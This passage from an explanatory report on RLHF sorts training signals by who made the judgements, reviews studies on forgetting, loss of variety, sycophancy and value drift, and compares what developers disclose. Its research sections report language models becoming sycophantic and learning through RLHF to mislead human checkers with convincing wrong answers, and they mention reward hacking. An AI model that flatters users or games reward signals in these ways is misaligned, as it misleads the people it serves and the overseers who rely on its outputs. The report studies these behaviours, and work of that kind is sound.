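| Thumbs in the GPT-4o update | a response | a reward signal, probably from a model that predicts thumbs | RLHF, narrow sense if so |
| Accepted and rejected Tab suggestions | a suggestion, implicitly | directly as the reward | RLHF, broad sense |
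| Simulated thumbs | nothing, since a model gives the rating | directly through the loss | AI feedback |
| Report that a cake was tasty | the result of following a response | directly as the reward, or through a learned reward function | RLHF, broad sense, loosely |
| Heart rate or exam result | nothing | a measurement | neither sense |

The last two rows can apply to the same system. A fitness agent might earn reward from a user's heart rate and sleep, which are measurements from a person but contain no judgement. If the user then says the training plan is miserable and the developer's system changes the reward in response, that complaint is human feedback, and it affects every measurement-based reward the agent earns afterwards.

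## Tracing a model's behaviour to human feedback: what controlled comparisons show

People often say that RLHF makes language models flattering or repetitive. Such behaviour could have any of four causes. Labellers may have preferred flattering answers. The reward model may have scored flattering answers highly even though labellers did not prefer them. The reinforcement learning algorithm may have turned a slight preference into a constant habit. Or the policy may have learned the habit earlier, by imitating another model's text. New instructions for labellers would help in the first case but not in the last. Researchers wrongly blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained by filtered fine-tuning.

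### Varying the route and the labeller

One way to separate these causes is to train four models from the same SFT model. People label a set of response pairs, and a language model labels the same pairs. Researchers fit a reward model to each set of labels. They use each reward model twice, once to select responses for filtered fine-tuning and once for reinforcement learning. Everything else, including the prompts, stays the same. The table shows what the four results would imply about a behaviour such as flattery.

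| | Flattery differs between the two labellers | Flattery is the same for both labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery differs between the two routes | labels and route both matter, perhaps only in combination | the optimiser is the likely cause, unless both labellers like flattery and one route amplifies it |
| Flattery is the same for both routes | the judgements are the cause, and filtering passes them on as fully as reinforcement learning does | the cause is something all four models share, such as the SFT data or a taste common to both labellers |

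Suppose a model flatters users in 12% of its answers after filtering on people's labels and in 30% after reinforcement learning on the same labels. With AI labels, the figures are 11% and 13%. Reinforcement learning then produces 18 percentage points more flattery than filtering does with people's labels, but only 2 more with AI labels. Sixteen of the 18 points depend on combining reinforcement learning with human feedback, so neither alone accounts for them.

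Replacing human labellers with an AI judge can hide the effect of the labels if the judge and the labellers have similar preferences, but training on reversed labels would reveal it. Researchers need to check for errors in the reward model separately, by having people judge the policy's new outputs and comparing those judgements with the reward model's scores.

### Generalisation and forgetting

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared three methods of summarising Reddit posts, two of which used the same human judgements. The first method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. The other two also used a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. PPO used the reward model to train the SFT model further,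 while best-of-16 used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model without further training.

GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 did best, followed by PPO and then SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. None of the models had trained on news articles, and all three did worse on them by similar amounts. In this task, the advantage over SFT came from using the reward model and did not require reinforcement learning.

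The results were different for instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues tested existing models of the same size. PPO beat best-of-16, and its lead over SFT was largest on unfamiliar instructions with several steps. But the SFT model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained using RLHF with PPO. The comparison therefore cannot show how a model would behave without any influence from RLHF.

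The best-known claim about the two routes comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter text-and-image Llama model on two tasks. One task was to combine the values of four playing cards in a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow a route through a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows success rates under the changed rules, with navigation scored by individual steps.

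| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A program supplied all the rewards in Chu and colleagues' experiments, so the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% doesn't show the effect of human judgements. Their result concerns imitation and reinforcement learning, and the two training methods differed in more than the optimiser. In reinforcement learning, the model saw the program's comments on its answers and could try again. Chu and colleagues also ran SFT before reinforcement learning, because the model needed it to produce answers in a stable format.

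*RL's Razor* isolated the cause more closely, in experiments on how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Its main language experiments trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers only for being correct, with no KL penalty. The researchers repeated the training dozens of times with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

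Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers and pushes the policy away from wrong ones. The researchers tested these two differences separately on the science questions.

| | Also learns from wrong answers | Learns only from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | GRPO: little forgetting | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting | SFT: more forgetting |

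The source of the answers made the difference. REINFORCE with these rewards matches filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples, so that kind of fine-tuning should also cause little forgetting. FeedME used samples from earlier models, so it would not have the same protection against forgetting.

*RL's Razor* explains the result by how far training moves the policy. The measure is the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, averaged over prompts from the new task:

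$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

A curve fitted to this one number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with images of digits. In that experiment, any even digit was an acceptable answer to a picture of an even digit, so the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the original model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting, but ordinary demonstrations may move a model far from its starting point.

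Distance from the original model is probably not the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) repeated the comparison on science questions with the same 3-billion-parameter model and examined its internal circuits, the groups of components that perform a task. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits even when the KL divergence did not show that its policy had stayed closer to the original.

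Other recent work puts more emphasis on the source of the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models fine-tuned on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B forgot much more than Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher. The Qwen model also beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions unlike its training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given a suitable source and enough data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons often confused the effect of the method with the effects of data quality, training settings and the strength of the base model.

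### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the PPO model. The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after PPO, but best-of-16 kept about as much variety in wording and meaning as SFT, or more. The reward model alone therefore does not explain this increase in similarity across posts. For summaries of the same post, where variety fell most, they report only SFT and PPO, so the effects of the reward model and the optimiser remain hard to separate.

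They then increased the KL penalty, which in theory should pull the policy back towards the more varied SFT model. Instead, variety within a prompt fell further and quality also fell, so the ideal solution to the RLHF objective poorly predicted PPO's results here.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling, offered a different explanation in 2025. They traced part of the loss of diversity to "typicality bias" in annotators. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding, annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that reproduced the annotators' judgements perfectly would therefore learn this preference too.

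The formula for the ideal policy shows how much damage a slight preference could do. Suppose the reward is a response's real quality, $q$, plus a bonus for being typical, and treat the base model as the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, labellers prefer the more typical joke only 55% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6 and the ideal policy tells that joke 92% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the figure is 65%. The labels favour the typical joke in both cases, and the training setting $\beta$ determines how much more often the policy tells it.

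Verbalized sampling is meant to recover the lost variety without retraining. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this works, training has made the other jokes less likely, but the model can still produce them. That result would not show that labellers caused the loss, since the same prompt might help whatever the cause.

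The advantage of verbalized sampling is also in doubt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models by asking for up to 100 different answers to simple questions. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89.3% of the possible answers and GPT-4o covered 77.6%. With a prompt that simply asked for all the answers, the Llama model covered 92.4% and GPT-4o covered 92.8%.

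Typicality bias cannot explain every loss of variety, because some losses happen before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The "Think" line lost most of its variety during SFT, and the "Instruct" line during DPO. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety across 15 tasks. But on school-level mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line, because the checkable reward favoured the most common correct method.

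SFT does not always reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can be more or less varied than their target data, depending on the model and dataset.

### Agreeable answers in preference data

The evidence that human judgements are to blame is more direct for sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta changed their answers to suit the user. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

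They then looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. If $\phi_i$ is 1 when the first response has more of feature $i$, −1 when it has less and 0 otherwise, the researchers predicted labellers' choices with:

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

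The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify such small effects. With $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of 56% to 44% would make the favoured response about 11 times as likely relative to the other under the ideal policy.

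Sharma and colleagues also kept the route fixed and varied the judge. They had a version of Claude 1.3 write 4,096 flattering responses to each of a set of common misconceptions, and a reward model picked the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 still picked a response that agreed with the user about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so only about 25% of the time, when no truthful response was available. The Claude 2 reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so this test does not show how much of the problem came from the human labels.

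Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary responses reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that the researchers measured. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic at the start, so earlier training must have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further narrows the claim that labellers reward flattery. The researchers examined three sets of human preferences using a grader that took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest when agreement was warranted, and preferring agreement in those cases does not reward flattery.

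### Convincing answers that are wrong

Labellers can also reward mistakes they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to check each program. Correctness barely changed after PPO, but the checkers approved more of the outputs. The last column covers outputs that were wrong both before and after PPO.

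| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | model of users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions | model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs | the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

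The programming experiment was not RLHF in either sense, because a program computed the reward. Wen and colleagues chose easy tests to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The tests' verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person and another. When the researchers used the same algorithm but rewarded true correctness, the trained model misled people far less often, so the difference came from the easy tests.

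The question-answering results have a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

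Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories and the newer Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or another of their fixes therefore accounts for part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators often lack the full context.

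That reply fairly describes some labelling work, but the experiment shows the risk of using judges who know too little. When the policy cannot find the right answer and the judge cannot check it, training can teach the policy little except how to persuade. The experiment does not show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the judge can read the story.

### Which stage sets a model's values

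Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closest to the four-model design, although no person labelled the pairs in their controlled test. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed, and agreed with the researchers on 92% of a sample of 100.

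SFT changed these positions quickly. On immigration, the average probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B rose by 0.38 after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most of that change came in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.15. Each shift matched the most common position in its dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies. If so, the neutrality that Llama 3 3B learned during SFT may have originated in GPT-3.5's preference training.

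The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, using one preference dataset with human labels and another with AI labels. They describe the further changes as minimal and attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses usually expressing similar values. But "minimal" understates some of their results. With the AI-labelled data, the probability of a supporting answer on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had changed the answers on immigration.

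For the controlled test, a language model wrote a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. The researchers marked the supporting response as preferred in one set of runs and reversed every label in another. On immigration, PPO hardly changed the probability that Llama 3 3B would give a supporting answer, with a change of 0.00 under the original labels and −0.02 under the reversed ones. With the original labels, DPO raised that probability by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. With the reversed labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because SFT had left it leaning towards support.

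The same labels therefore had very different effects depending on the training method, and under DPO different labels produced different values. PPO's result depends partly on the KL penalty, since the policy moved further when the researchers weakened the penalty. A developer who used PPO with a strong penalty could reverse every label, see almost no change, and wrongly conclude that labels do not matter.

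### Claims that survive and comparisons still missing

Several familiar claims about RLHF hold up only in a narrower form.

| Usual claim | What the experiments support |
|---|---|
| RLHF generalises better than SFT | Training on the policy's own samples usually causes less forgetting, with or without human feedback. Well-matched demonstrations can close much of the gap. |
| RLHF reduces variety | PPO and DPO often do, and labellers' taste for typical text may contribute. SFT sometimes removes more. |
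| RLHF makes models sycophantic | Some human preference data slightly favours agreement, and training can amplify it. Sycophancy also appears before reinforcement learning. |
| RLHF teaches models to mislead people | Rewarding answers that a judge cannot check favours convincing mistakes. Nobody has measured the effect on people after correcting the question-answering experiment. |
| RLHF gives a model its values | SFT data often matters more. Preference labels can change values when the two responses clearly differ and the route lets the policy move. |

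Separate studies have tested each half of the four-model design. Lee and colleagues replaced human labels with AI ones without changing the training route, but they mainly measured which policy people preferred and how harmless it was. Swamy and colleagues compared offline with online training using the same human labels, but they measured the quality of summaries. Nobody seems to have crossed human and AI labels with filtering and reinforcement learning and then measured sycophancy or variety. It also appears that nobody has corrected human labels for typicality bias, retrained the same model and checked whether its variety returned.

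Another gap is that most of the controlled training runs used models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the balance between routes may be different in much larger ones.

A leading model could relabel all of HelpSteer3's human comparisons for about $400 at most. Most of the experiment's cost would come from training the four policies and paying people to judge their answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

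## Classifying a model from what its developer discloses

Outsiders depend on what a developer publishes to learn who labelled each pair of responses and what the algorithm did with the labels. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) documents its Olmo 3 models well enough for outsiders to classify their main training signals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe post-training in a few sentences each, which is too little to answer most of the five questions.

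### Olmo 3: an open recipe

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Interconnects' newsletter post announcing the models, *Olmo 3*, lists the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report as part of the release. The report, also titled *Olmo 3* (2025), covers two main lines of models, Think and Instruct, which both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained another line, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

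*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the preference data more closely. The DPO stage has three parts, two of which contain 125,000 pairs each. One of these uses delta learning, which always treats Qwen3-32B's answer as better than Qwen3-0.6B's. In the other, a GPT model judges the responses. The table classifies these two parts and the stages before and after them.

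| Stage | What the model trains on | Who or what makes the judgements | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | responses in Ai2's Dolci datasets | nobody, as far as the loss is concerned | not RLHF in the narrow sense; broad sense only if people's ratings selected the responses |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs | 125,000 pairs of answers from two Qwen models | a fixed rule | neither sense |
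| DPO, GPT-judged pairs | 125,000 pairs | a GPT model | AI feedback, so neither sense |
| Reinforcement learning | the policy's own answers | programs for mathematics, code and instruction following; a language model for general chat | neither sense; the language model's scores are AI feedback |

The condition in the first row matters because developers can use people's ratings to select the responses for supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for its FeedME models. A reader who doubts the classification of Olmo 3 can check the dataset.

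Less than a month later, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1. According to Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1*, Ai2 produced the new Think model by running the original reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The model gained more than 20 points on a test of instruction following. Its classification stays the same because the extra training used the same kinds of reward.

Researchers also used the open data to look for the source of the model's sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the SFT model separately on each large part of the preference data. The GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than the delta-learning pairs, which no person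 or model had judged. Someone who knew only that Ai2 had used "preference tuning" might have attributed the sycophancy to human labellers who preferred flattering answers.

### Anthropic: workers who select preferences

Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, on 1 September 2026. The *System Card* describes post-training in a single sentence, about making the model an assistant whose behaviour "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution". In a separate paragraph, it lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as the ways crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models.

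"Preference selection" describes a human judgement, and on its ordinary meaning that judgement evaluates something. But the paragraph concerns Anthropic's models in general, and it does not specify what happens to the selections. At least three recipes would fit it:

- Anthropic fits a reward model to the workers' choices and trains the policy against it, which is RLHF in the narrow sense.
- Anthropic uses the choices to decide which finished checkpoint to release, which is human feedback but not RLHF.
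- Anthropic uses the choices to correct an AI judge's labels, which is RLHF with AI labels filling in.

The card refers to the constitution but does not establish whether a model still labels responses by written principles, as in Constitutional AI. It mentions "synthetic data generated by other models", which could mean demonstrations, prompts, preference labels or ordinary text for the first stage of training. A heading elsewhere in the card refers to reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments, so Anthropic did use reinforcement learning, but the training description does not identify the source of the reward. The description also does not mention data from users.

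Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" between the training summary in the new card and those in earlier cards. If so, the new card leaves the same questions unanswered.

### OpenAI: interactions, vendors and grading

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on data and training, which says that the company's reasoning models learn to think before they answer through reinforcement learning. That section does not mention human feedback, AI feedback or user data. The card's overview attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not identify the grader. It could be a program, a reward model fitted to human labels or a language model applying a written policy, and each would lead to a different classification.

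OpenAI gives more detail about its safety prompts. It used an automated attacker to generate some of the training data that made Astra harder to trick, but such prompts are not feedback.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, describes data from people in two places. One is "other sources", where OpenAI writes that the company and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks" and gives the example of experienced professionals who created data representing real knowledge work. A lawyer hired for this might write a model contract (a demonstration), list what a good contract must contain (a rubric), or choose between two drafts by a model (a preference label). Only the preference label is human feedback in the strict sense.

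In the section on user data, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on interactions with the model itself, and "yes" for interactions with its other services. It says that, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". An interaction could be a prompt, a whole conversation, a correction or a thumbs-down. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward for GPT-4o in 2025, but the 2026 form does not show whether it did so again.

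OpenAI also names three of the models that generated synthetic data: GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It adds that specialised internal and third-party models may have written examples for instruction following, reasoning and safety. The form therefore contains more detail about AI-generated data than the system card, but not whether any model judged Astra's responses.

### Google: "human-preference data"

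Google's wording is the shortest and the most explicit about using human preferences. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* from November 2025 lists instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data" among the post-training data. Google (2026) repeated the phrase in a summary of Gemini's training content for the EU, dated 21 July 2026.

The phrase establishes that the training data included people's preferences, which is more than the other two companies establish. It does not specify whose outputs people compared. Because Google lists reinforcement learning data separately, readers also cannot tell whether the preferences were used to provide the reward, train the policy directly through a loss such as DPO's, or select examples for fine-tuning. These documents predate Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google updated on 13 October 2026 according to Google DeepMind's *Model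 cards*, so the verdict below covers only the earlier models.

The table sets out what the wording supports for each company.

| Question | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: did people judge? | yes for Anthropic's models in general; unanswered for this one | unanswered | yes |
| Object: whose outputs? | unanswered | unanswered | unanswered |
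| Content: evaluation or example? | evaluation, in "preference selection" | unanswered | evaluation, in "human-preference data" |
| Route to the weights | unanswered | unanswered | unanswered |
| Optimiser | reinforcement learning, with an unstated reward | reinforcement learning, with an unstated grader | reinforcement learning, with no stated link to the preferences |
| RLHF, narrow sense? | not established | not established | not established |
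| RLHF, broad sense? | not established | not established | yes, if people compared model outputs |

"Not established" does not mean "no", because all three companies may train reward models on human comparisons, and their older publications describe doing so. But readers can draw the wrong conclusion about a model from an older publication, as many people who studied text-davinci-002 did from Ouyang and colleagues' paper.

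### What disclosure standards ask for

Casper and colleagues proposed a list of details that developers using RLHF should publish. On human feedback, they ask for:

- how the developer selected and trained the evaluators
- how it chose the examples they judged
- what type of feedback they gave, such as comparisons or scores
- how it checked the quality of the feedback

They also ask for a description of pretraining, the loss used to fit the reward model, how the developer treated disagreement between evaluators, and evaluations of both the reward model and the policy. A developer who answered all this would settle most of the five questions. However, the list presupposes RLHF with human evaluators and has no separate item for preference labels from a model, which may now outnumber the human ones.

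The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the most opaque areas. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall does not measure how much more secretive companies became, because the index also changed. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Rankings among the six companies scored every year are better evidence of how disclosure changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta and OpenAI ranked first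 and second in this group in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

The index includes indicators for newly made human data, the instructions given to the people who make it, and how companies treat those workers. Other indicators cover the source and purpose of synthetic data. Together, these come closer than most documents to identifying where the feedback came from, but a company could describe its human data without separating preference labels from demonstrations.

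In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google lists "human preference and tool-use data" in its post-training dataset and writes that it acquires data using "most of these industry methods". Google scored 0 on data acquisition methods because it did not say which methods it used.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template, the form OpenAI filled in for Astra. Its sections cover public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources. It has no field for preference labels, the number of annotators or their instructions. The examples of user data are "user input and prompts", with no mention of ratings. In the synthetic data section, providers list the models that generated the data, but they can do so without saying whether those models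 wrote responses or judged them.

The template sorts data by where it came from because it is meant to help copyright holders and others find out what material went into a model. Prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would both go under user data, although only the ratings could make the training RLHF.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories use its model documentation form to describe the main stages of training, what the model is designed to optimise, the methods and resources used to annotate data, and the models and methods used to generate synthetic data. A fully completed form could settle the classification, but signatories prepare it for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing the information.

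| Standard | Preference labels | Annotators | AI-generated data | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues' list | yes, by type of feedback | yes, including selection and training | no separate item | yes, but voluntary |
| Transparency index, 2025 | only within human-made data | yes, including instructions and treatment | yes, source and purpose | yes, but voluntary |
| EU training summary | no field | no field | yes, including the models used | yes, by law |
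| EU code's documentation form | only within annotation | methods and resources | models and methods | no |

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method, size and dataset construction from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Competition is a credible motive for secrecy about human data in particular, since Lambert reports that the industry treats preference labels as an advantage over rivals. Klyman and colleagues point to a simpler explanation, that some companies have little incentive to lead on transparency.

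Both of OpenAI's reasons apply more strongly to some details than to others. A rival could copy a labelling guide or a clever choice of prompts, and an attacker who read the rules behind a safety reward could look for cases the rules don't cover. But rivals have known since at least 2022 that companies fit reward models to human comparisons, and an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that people, rather than a model, made the comparisons. A developer can answer the five questions without publishing any label, prompt or instruction.

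Exact statements are riskier for a developer because they are easier to get wrong. A company that reports 100,000 human comparisons may later find that contractors pasted in a chatbot's verdicts. It could reduce this risk by reporting what it asked annotators to do and how it checked their work. A vague phrase such as "human-preference data" would be no more accurate in that case, but outsiders would find the error harder to notice.

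Disclosing where a model's feedback came from helps researchers studying why the model flatters its users, because it tells them whether to examine labellers' instructions, an AI judge or a fixed rule. Researchers could separate the parts of Olmo 3's preference data because Ai2 had released them. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in GPT-4o. Disclosure also matters to users, who might rate answers differently if they knew that their ratings trained the next model.

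### Sentences that would settle the classification

A developer could answer the five questions in a paragraph. The following statements describe an imaginary model, with invented numbers. A reader could use them to classify the human comparisons as RLHF in the narrow sense, the principle-based comparisons as AI feedback, and the rewards for mathematics as neither. The reader could also see that users' ratings were human feedback but were never used to train the model.

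- "People made 120,000 comparisons between responses. We told them not to use AI and checked a sample of their work."
- "The responses came from earlier checkpoints of this model, apart from 20,000 pairs in a public dataset of other models' responses."
- "A language model made another 400,000 comparisons by applying principles that our staff wrote."
- "We fitted one reward model to the human comparisons and another to the language model's, then used both as rewards for the policy's own responses in reinforcement learning."
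- "Programs computed the reward for mathematics and code from answer keys and tests."
- "People wrote all the responses we used for supervised fine-tuning, without seeing a model's answer, and we did not distil any other model."
- "Users' thumbs ratings helped us choose which checkpoint to release. We did not train on them."
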